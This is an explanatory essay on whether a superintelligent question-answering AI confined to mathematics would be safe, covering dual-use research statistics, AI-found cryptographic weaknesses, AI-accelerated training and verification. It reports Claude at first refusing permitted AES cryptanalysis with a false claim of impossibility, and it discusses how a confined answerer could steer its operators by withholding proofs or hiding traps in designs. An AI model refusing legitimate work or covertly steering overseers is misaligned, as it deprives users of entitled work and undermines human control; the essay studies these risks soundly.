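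Preprint servers, where scientists post papers before journals review them, allow a more direct approach. Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, screened about 52,000 papers posted on the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025, using word filters and then a large language model. They describe this as the first systematic analysis of its kind. Their method comes much closer to measuring density than the journals' records do, because it applies the same test to all the papers, whether or not anyone had raised a concern about them. It could also be used on papers in mathematics or climate science. But the results would depend heavily on the language model's judgement, and a screen for known kinds of danger would probably miss a new one.

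### Official lists of research of concern

Governments have also tried to define hazardous research directly. From 2012, US policy combined a list of 15 agents and toxins with a list of seven experimental effects, such as making a pathogen more harmful. Research that involved a listed agent or toxin and a listed effect could count as "dual use research of concern" if officials expected that someone could directly misapply it to pose a significant threat.

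The main source of numbers is *High Risk Research* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, told GAO that they supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. NIH made 59,063 awards to outside researchers in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026), so the listed agents appeared in roughly one project in 200 to 300. The comparison is inexact because the first count may include projects in NIH's own laboratories.

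That rate overstates the density of dangerous work, since most work on a dangerous microbe is not itself dangerous. The US health department also set up a stricter review for experiments expected to make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the department's preparedness agency, lists only four projects that went through it. Reviewers accepted two with changes and rejected the relevant parts of the other two. Anyone using these records to estimate the hazard of medical research could start from hundreds of projects a year or from four in total.

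The government has the data for a better figure, but the public cannot see it. GAO found that agencies regularly report to the White House how many projects used a listed agent, how many were likely to produce one of the seven effects, and how many met the full definition. Dividing the last number by the first would give something like a density for research on the listed agents.

The definitions have since changed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (科技导报, 2026), an article in a Chinese science magazine, reports that the order led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. If all 40 were NIH awards, they were about one in 1,400 of that year's 55,394. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable,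 and that some of the suspended work concerned antibodies with no direct link to a pathogen.

The count also depended on who made it. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff at its infectious-disease institute had identified the projects that might qualify, then shortened the list using their own judgement. NIH's deputy director ordered them to submit the full list.

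*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It drops the list of agents in favour of a "risk-based approach". It bans federal funding for research with any harmful biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The definition of those consequences includes information hazards. Doubtful cases go to a new independent review body.

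A list of agents makes counting easy but misses anything not on it. The new test can catch an unlisted microbe, but two reasonable reviewers may apply it differently. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told the Chinese magazine's reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. ASM fears it will be too strict, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes ASM's warning that the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks. Agencies' detailed guidance was due in mid-November 2026, and ASPR's page does not yet list any reviews under the new policy.

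The policy could eventually produce much better statistics. Every scientist who applies for federal life-science funding must now state in writing whether the project meets or might meet the definition. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year, which would give an estimate of how many hazardous projects applicants miss or conceal. But scientists have reason to understate risks, because declaring one brings months of review, and also to overstate them, because failing to declare one can lose them up to five years of federal funding.

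Even if these statistics improve, they will cover only part of an answerer's hazard. The policy allows purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will monitor developments in AI and biology but has not banned the use of AI in hazardous projects. An answerer's replies would therefore mostly fall outside the definition until someone used them in a laboratory.

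These records don't measure severity either. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) says that the probability of any particular outcome is unknown and the safety data are incomplete. The benefits are uncertain too. Of eight experts GAO interviewed about gain-of-function research, four said it had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses, and four disagreed.

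The largest gap is that the journal screening and the official lists cover only the life sciences. Mathematics and climate modelling have no comparable count. Governments may never have made such lists for those fields because the fields are safe, or because nobody checked. Flagged work appears to be a small minority even in biology, but the available numbers can't be used to estimate how much smaller that minority is elsewhere.

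### Do past rates apply to a superintelligent answerer?

The historical record cannot give absolute densities, because all these rates describe human researchers, whose theories usually took a long time, sometimes decades, to be put to use. Other people had to notice the connection, develop the method and build something, which gave society time to prepare. An answerer could supply many of these intermediate steps in an afternoon. An answer that was harmless in 1990, because nobody could do anything with it, might exceed the harm threshold today. The answerer would also take on problems that defeated human researchers, so its answers would not resemble a random sample of past papers.

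A defender of confinement can reply that the ranking of fields might still hold for a superintelligent answerer, but an operator could not use the ranking alone to decide whether to open any field at all. If the answerer made every field a hundred times as hazardous, mathematics would remain the safest of the three in the example and the life sciences the most dangerous, so the operator would still open the same field first. But the two open fields would produce 60 hazardous answers instead of 0.6.

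The increase is also likely to differ across fields. It should be greatest in the most theoretical subjects, where results used to take longest to reach practical use. A biologist's answer about a virus was always close to use, and someone who wants to misuse it still needs a laboratory, materials and skill, whereas a mathematical method can become working software in a day. Mathematics may therefore lose more of the protection that this delay gave it, particularly if its results are applied in other fields.

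The larger the original gap, the less this matters. In the example, mathematics starts out a fifth as hazardous as climate science and a hundredth as hazardous as the life sciences. If the answerer multiplied the hazard of mathematics by ten and left climate science unchanged, mathematics would become the more hazardous of the two. For mathematics to overtake the life sciences, its hazard would have to grow by a factor more than a hundred times theirs. A ranking based on human experience is therefore a reasonable guide when fields are very far apart in hazard, as number theory and virology are, but a poor one when they look about equally safe.

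## Is pure mathematics a low-hazard field?

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that "real mathematics has no effects on war." He gave number theory and relativity as examples, and thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a military use for either for many years. Encryption based on number theory, the study of whole numbers, now protects bank payments, private messages and many military communications. Someone who solved the right problems in number theory could read them, so the field can be hazardous even though it still looks harmless compared with virology.

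### How number theory came to guard secrets

For most of history, two people who wanted to write in code had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976, removes that need. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the following year, does this with prime numbers. With very small primes it works like this:

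1. Alice picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
2. She publishes 33 along with a second number, 3. The pair is her public key.
3. Bob wants to send her the number 4. He cubes it, which gives 64, and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31.
4. Alice raises 31 to the power 7, her secret key, and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. She gets 4.

Alice worked out the 7 from her primes. She subtracted one from each and multiplied the results, which gave 2 × 10 = 20. Then she looked for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can do the same. With a real key, the number to be split usually has more than 600 digits, and no published method could split it in a useful time on an ordinary computer. The last step works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth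 century.

RSA is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard, and nobody has proved that it is. Other public-key systems rely on different problems, mostly involving elliptic curves or lattices, that have resisted attack so far. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could factor numbers quickly and would defeat the usual elliptic-curve systems too. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore run public competitions for post-quantum encryption, which should withstand quantum computers.

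An operator could refuse a user who asks a mathematical AI for a fast way to factor numbers. It is much harder to guard against a theorem that could help break codes but has no visible connection with them.

### How a theorem becomes an attack

In 1997 Ernst Kani, a mathematician at Queen's University in Canada, published a study in algebraic geometry, which deals with shapes defined by equations. The study examined how two elliptic curves (each the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x) can combine into a more complicated geometric object. One result was a condition for when that object splits into two separate curves again.

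Fourteen years later, David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed a new way for two people to agree on a key. The secret was a path from one elliptic curve to another through an enormous network of curves. The endpoints were public, but finding the path between them seemed infeasible even with a quantum computer. SIKE, an encryption scheme built on this idea, reached the fourth round of NIST's competition in July 2022.

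Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, broke SIKE before the month was over. SIKE could not work unless its users published where the secret path sent certain points. Castryck and Decru used those points to test guesses about a small piece of the path. For each guess, they combined two curves that depended on it, followed a chain of maps, and checked whether the result split in two. Kani's theorem guarantees a split if the guess is right, and a wrong guess almost never produces one.

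An attacker could therefore recover the path one piece at a time. Similarly, a lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. The attack found a key for the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

No reviewer in 1997 could have flagged Kani's theorem, because the scheme it was later used to break did not exist yet. The theorem has also helped defenders, because SQIsign uses the same way of combining curves to run faster. SQIsign is a digital signature scheme, which means it proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It is one of the nine schemes in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

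### What AI found in July 2026

HAWK, another scheme on NIST's list, relied on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. It disguised a well-known grid, and a forger would have to work out how. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would make this much easier by roughly halving the number of dimensions, but they had not found one that would work against HAWK.

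Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Its supervisor was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a target, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) put the running time at under four hours on a 96-core server. The estimates for the two versions meant for real use fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182, so attacking either is still far from feasible.

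Anthropic published the attack on July 28, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from the competition the next day. Doubling the size of its keys would have restored its security but made it too inefficient to compete. Leo Ducas, one of the designers, stresses in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the attack exposed a weakness in one design and that the underlying mathematics had not failed.

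Claude was only slightly ahead of the human researchers. Ducas recalls three or four earlier attacks that came very close, and van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route.

Anthropic's other main result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once both sides share a key. The standard version scrambles data in ten or more rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Claude at first refused to try, answering that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After blunt encouragement, it found an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still impractical because it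 requires about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the victim's key.

Less famous ciphers may be more vulnerable. The best attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, used to need about 2^86 steps, but Claude's runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic warns that many ciphers now in use have had too little scrutiny and may contain serious weaknesses.

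The AES result also shows how hard it would be to review an answerer's mathematics before release. Claude found the attack in about a week, but two researchers who were not cryptographers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

### The warnings of November and December

Rumours spread in November that AI companies had broken the encryption that protects the internet. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) traces much of this talk to a misreading of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had predicted that AI-discovered algorithms would break some deployed systems.

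On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, containing results by an unreleased version of Claude. One describes a quantum attack on the mathematical problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM already helps protect about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, usually alongside an older algorithm.

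Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and they assessed them as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Both standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them efficient. As CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains, the attack's running time grows roughly like

n^(c log n),

where n is the size of each structured component and c depends on how many components there are. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected, so the attack would be a serious threat if n were enormous. But both standards keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding components.

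If c were 1 and the formula left nothing out, the attack would take 256^8, or 2^64, operations when n is 256. The real number is far above 2^1000, even for the smallest versions of the standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains fewer than 2^300 atoms. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether they can make it efficient enough to matter.

Anthropic also released the proofs in Lean. An answerer that could return only computer-checked proofs might therefore have published the attack too.

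Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity bodies issued a warning on a different subject. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Eight technology companies backed the call. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

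On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they were the source. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

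The next day, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quoted Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat. Nobody has publicly named the affected systems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings break those systems or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

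Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, points out that weakening an assumption does not necessarily break the encryption built on it. The lattice attack is an example.

Even without details, the announcement is the type of information hazard that Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because rival laboratories and intelligence agencies now know that there is something to find and that two teams found it separately. Rumours also did damage. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to make sense of the week's warnings.

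### Would broken encryption count as mass harm?

An attack on encryption is less directly dangerous than a pathogen. It could let criminals empty bank accounts and impersonate software companies, and give a hostile state access to the computers that run hospitals or electricity grids. People might die as a result, but the attacker would first have to use that access to cause physical damage. The attack would also be easier to stop than a spreading virus, because engineers can replace a broken algorithm.

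But replacement takes time. President Trump signed an order in June giving US agencies until 2030 to upgrade key exchange on their most important systems, until 2031 to upgrade signatures and until 2035 to finish. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that some equipment has its encryption built in for its whole working life. Adversaries are also storing encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later, and upgrades won't protect messages they have already copied.

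The harm from a mathematical answer therefore depends heavily on timing. The attack on HAWK did almost no harm because nobody was using HAWK. The same attack could have been a disaster if it had been published ten years after HAWK became a standard. Of the year's known results, only the withheld ones seem likely to pass a high harm threshold, and an estimate of the dual-use density of mathematics based on published papers would miss them.

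### The case for looking for flaws

Many cryptographers want AI to keep attacking their work. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for laying foundations of modern cryptography, defends the practice in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest. She argues that people trust encryption because it has survived attacks, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She favours caution in disclosing dangerous results but opposes slowing discovery.

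The record supports much of this. SIKE and HAWK both failed before anyone had to rely on them. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found were already in the mathematics, and a hostile government could have found them first and kept them secret.

Failed attacks are useful too. Three of Anthropic's four lattice papers support the security of lattice encryption, and Claude found no better attack on mainstream systems that use lattices without the extra structure. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. It asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Defenders would lose all of this help if cryptography were a closed field.

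But the argument holds only if defenders learn of a finding before attackers do. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, at least a month before publishing, and reported its latest findings to the government. A question-answering AI open to the public would give a bank and a thief the same answer at the same time. The thief needs to break into only one system, while the bank has to upgrade all of its systems and wait for its suppliers.

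Past cases suggest that secrecy can give defenders time, though how much varies. In 1974 the IBM team designing an earlier US encryption standard discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their cipher against it and, at the NSA's request, told nobody. Outside researchers did not publish the method until about 1990. Clifford Cocks, a British government mathematician, secretly invented an equivalent of RSA in 1973, only four years before its public inventors. This year two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other.

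The defenders' case is therefore a good argument for trusted access, in which vetted cryptographers could ask an answerer to attack the systems they maintain, but not for opening the subject to everyone.

### Mathematics that speeds up AI

Mathematical answers could also help people build more powerful AI. An operator confines the answerer to get its benefits without the dangers of an unrestricted system, so the confinement partly fails if the answers help a careless developer build an unrestricted system sooner.

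AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same procedure for problems in pure mathematics, such as arranging spheres, and practical ones, such as scheduling work in a data centre. A user supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

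Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 percent and improved on it in about 20 percent. One improvement was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications. The previous best, Volker Strassen's 1969 method, uses 49.

A theorem that shows how to save one multiplication in 49 could lead directly to faster AI, because matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time in training a model. The saving compounds when a computer divides a large matrix into a 4 × 4 arrangement of smaller ones and repeats the method inside each. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds would save about 12 percent of the multiplications. However, such methods also require more additions and more movement of data, which can easily cancel the gain.

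The speed-up Google reported came from engineering. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made a key operation 23 percent faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. A better scheduling rule also recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

If an operator closed algorithm design but left theorems open, the mathematics it released could still make AI training more efficient. For example, Muon, a training method that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts a model's parameters using a technique for approximating matrices that goes back to a 1933 paper by Günther Schulz. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that Muon needed only about half as much computation as the usual method to train a model to the same standard, a saving worth as much to a developer as doubling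 its supply of chips.

Similar tools have since become freely available. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that the Japanese company Sakana AI released in September 2025, found a record-breaking way to pack circles into a square. It also produced a better rule for sharing work among the parts of a language model during training.

A cheaper training method is harder to judge as a hazard than broken encryption, because people who think AI is advancing too slowly would count the method as a benefit. For people who fear rapid progress, it may be worse than broken encryption, since engineers can replace a weak cipher but nobody can withdraw a training method once competitors have read it.

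### Would closing cryptography and algorithms leave a safe remainder?

An operator might respond by closing off cryptography and algorithm design while keeping the rest of mathematics open. The companies are already trying something similar. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports a warning that a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". The joint statement of December 5 says both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

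OpenAI also signed the part of that statement that defends early tests of what models can do. The two positions are compatible if a small team runs the tests and everyone else avoids the subject, but neither company has described such an arrangement.

A ban on attacks would stop the most direct requests, such as the one for a factoring algorithm after which Claude switched to a weaker model. It would not stop the mathematics that leads up to them, which comes from several branches:

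| Branch | Result | What it helped attack | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic geometry | Kani's theorem on combining curves | SIKE | Broken |
| Lattice theory | Van Gent and Pulles's theorem on symmetries | HAWK | Withdrawn |
| Algebraic number theory | Anthropic's work on structured lattices | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | None so far |
| Complexity theory | OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Structured lattices | None known |

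The last of these came from a question about the limits of computation in general. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow, whatever the method. OpenAI proved it false, and CIRG notes that researchers have already used the result to build new attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers but are only slightly faster than exponential.

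It may not be enough for the answerer to refuse the further step that made each of these theorems harmful, as a supporter of the ban might propose, because that step may be the easy one. Ducas says of HAWK that finding the right direction is harder, and that the final step is often easier because researchers know where they want to go. An answerer that supplied new theorems about lattices and refused only the attack would be doing the hard part, and the attacker could finish alone or with a weaker AI system that had no such rule.

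The ban would be more effective where a wide gap remained between a theorem and its use. Kani's theorem went unused in cryptography for 25 years, partly because few people knew both cryptography and the relevant geometry. If capable, unrestricted AI systems are widely available, they could search new theorems for uses within days, and the gap would give little protection.

An operator could go further and bar the AI from every branch of mathematics that contributes to cryptography. That would exclude number theory, lattices, algebraic geometry and much of theoretical computer science, along with the linear algebra that AI training depends on. The theory of infinite sets and large parts of topology, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend, would probably remain. These fields look safe, but Hardy thought the same of number theory, which is now used in cryptography.

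Another option is to allow only famous conjectures from a fixed list, most of which would be harmless. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November did not provide a way to factor large numbers, and codebreakers could already assume it was true.

But such a list would probably include P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If the answer is yes and the proof supplies a practical method, that method could break almost all public-key encryption. Knodel points out that a slow method might break nothing, but knowing that the answer is yes would still prompt codebreakers to look for a faster one. An operator would have to remove that problem from the list and recognise any others like it.

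Most theorems will still never help an attacker. In October OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that the results alarmed some leading cryptographers, who worried about where such advances might lead. Even if experts examined 300 such results and found none hazardous, the sample would be about a thousand times too small to confirm the density of hazardous results that the worked example assumes for mathematics.

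A delay before publication might achieve more than a narrower list of subjects. Anthropic gave cryptographers two weeks with the lattice results, and an answerer's operator could hold back every new theorem for a similar period while specialists using AI tools looked for attacks. They could warn the owners of vulnerable systems and keep the most dangerous results private for longer. They would miss some attacks, as anyone reading Kani in 1997 would have. They would also need to keep pace with a machine that can produce hundreds of theorems at a time.

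## Could an answerer confined to mathematics transform anything?

Yudkowsky described the most tightly restricted mathematical answerer in a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, since that seems safer than one that acts. Bob replies that extra safety is worth having only if the system stays useful, and he keeps finding ways a hostile answerer could get around her precautions. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon, runs it inside layers of simulation, tells it nothing about humans and limits its replies to a few bits. Bob still doesn't trust it, because even a reply that picks one of two policies could steer the world towards a hostile AI.

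Alice's last design is the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a system of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. The oracle works like this:

1. People choose a theorem in advance.
2. The AI looks for a proof from the ZF axioms and passes it to a verifier.
3. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.
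4. Thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys the verifier, so nobody ever reads the proof.

Bob agrees that this might be safe but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world.

He argues first that the hard part of useful mathematics is choosing which theorem to prove. Bob speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works on making AI safe, and says its researchers almost never have an exact theorem in hand without knowing whether it is true. When they do, they settle the question within about a week. If they had always had Alice's machine, their field might be a week or a month ahead. Second, he argues that letting the AI choose the theorems would make it dangerous again. If it could propose a design for an AI and prove something about that design,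 it would have a rich channel for influencing the people who build AI, and could hide a trap in the design.

By "useful", Bob means able to protect the world from other superintelligent AI systems. He accepts that some branches of mathematics would advance by decades, and he doesn't discuss the economy. A machine could therefore transform mathematics, or even industry, and still be useless in his sense.

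### What have people done with the proofs of 2026?

AI has now carried out Alice's example. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. The verification went much as in the dialogue. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Volunteers confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, ran the proof through several independent checkers, and certified it within a day, without needing to understand the argument. But nobody burned the proof, so mathematicians can still study it.

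The table lists this result and three others that AI produced in the autumn.

| Result | What it establishes | Uses outside mathematics so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (September) | The standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with a smooth flow developing a singularity in finite time | None known |
| Local smoothing conjecture (October) | A limit on how sharply waves can focus, which also settles two other central conjectures of analysis | None known |
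| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory (October) | The theory of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions | None known |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution | A guarantee for a test that already worked |

The guarantee in the last row comes from the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved at the same time. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast primality test that is always right if the generalized hypothesis is true. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, an online fact check, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that such tests "seem to work". Programmers were already using a randomised version whose chance of error, after 40 rounds, is below one in 10^24, so the proof removed only a negligible doubt.

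Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, says that the proof will not provide "some magical new technology". Its immediate effect is within mathematics, where hundreds of published results that began with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" no longer need that condition.

The Navier–Stokes question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The result seems closer to practice, since engineers use those equations to design aircraft and pipelines, but Kovac reports in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that any applications may be years away, if they ever arrive. Engineers already solve the equations approximately on computers. And because a real fluid is made of molecules, the equations stop describing it long before any quantity, such as velocity,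 becomes infinite.

These proofs changed little partly because people outside mathematics had already acted as if the statements were true. Physicists have used Yang–Mills theory for half a century without a proof that it exists. If experts already give a statement a 99 percent chance, learning that it is true gives them only about 0.015 bits of information, compared with one bit from a fair coin toss.

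Bob was right about his own example, at least so far. The Riemann proof is only weeks old, and Yates compares it to learning the structure of the atom before nuclear power existed. If the proof leads to something practical, it will probably be through its methods, which the thermite would have destroyed.

### Is choosing the theorem the hard part?

Generations of mathematicians have left many precise, unsolved problems, and AI systems are working through them cheaply. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, describes how OpenAI solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each. The main question in each had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

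Cheap proofs strengthen Bob's premise in one respect. If anyone can settle a precise question for the price of a laptop, knowing which question to ask becomes the scarce skill. Yates similarly thinks that producing mathematics may no longer be much of a bottleneck.

People had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as a goal long before, but they also had to choose a route to it. Alpöge had noticed two ideas working together in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a situation that resembled it. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Much of the later argument used mathematics outside his expertise, and he released the argument before he had mastered it.

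AI systems can make some of these choices alone. *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier and Rafi, 2026) discusses the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians thought the conjecture was true and tried to prove it. An OpenAI model disproved it using algebraic number theory, which few people working on the problem would have thought to use. Schneier and Rafi judged in August that AI was very good at recombining known ideas but had not yet built a substantial new theory. Proofs from the following three months make the second part of that judgment look less secure.

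Users can also let the AI make some of the choices without letting it pick the theorem. Suppose an engineer wants a faster way to sort data. She could ask for a proof that some program of at most 10,000 bits sorts any list within a stated number of steps, which specifies what the program must do but not how. If the verdict is 1, she asks whether such a program exists with 0 as its first bit, then fixes the second bit in the same way, and so on. After about 10,000 questions she has the program, even though she chose every theorem and each reply was a single bit.

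This would be expensive under Alice's design, which destroys a verifier after every answer, but the example weakens Bob's premise. An engineer doesn't need to know the right theorem if she can write a precise specification. Bob's worry about influence returns, though, because the answerer cannot prove anything false but can withhold a proof and so push the engineer from one program towards another. This lets it choose among all the programs that meet her specification. That hardly matters for sorting, but the specification for a program that controls a power station or trains an AI would have to exclude every dangerous choice.

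Writing such a specification is hard even for experts with plenty of time. The Clay Mathematics Institute published its official description of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000 and offered a $1 million prize for solving it. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

### Proofs that software works

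A bare verdict of 1 would be worth the most in software. Engineers can state in logic that a program never reads outside its own memory, and a valid proof of that statement covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. This method, called formal verification, suits Alice's machine well because people fix the theorem beforehand and nobody needs to read the proof.

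In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying surgeries. The software had tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20. That program could not have been proved memory-safe, and the failure to find a proof would have been a warning. Microsoft and Google have each reported that about 70 percent of the serious security flaws in some of their main products involve memory errors.

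Such proofs take so much work that engineers rarely write them. The best-known example is for seL4, the small core of an operating system, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia verified in 2009. The code was about 8,700 lines long and the proof about 200,000. The project took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. The team found 144 defects while proving the code correct. At the same rate, verifying the 30 million or more lines of the Linux kernel would take around 70,000 person-years.

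AI could change this calculation. The Riemann proof has 85 times as many lines as seL4's, and the earliest step in Alpöge's timeline dates from October 6, less than seven weeks before the release. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different languages and software proofs involve more tedious case-checking than deep ideas. A proof can also be longer than it needs to be. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Claude and a team at Anthropic cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000 within five days. Still, an AI system that can write and then compress a proof of this size should be able to take over much of the labour that made seL4 so expensive. Someone would still have to write the specifications for ordinary software and update them whenever the software changed.

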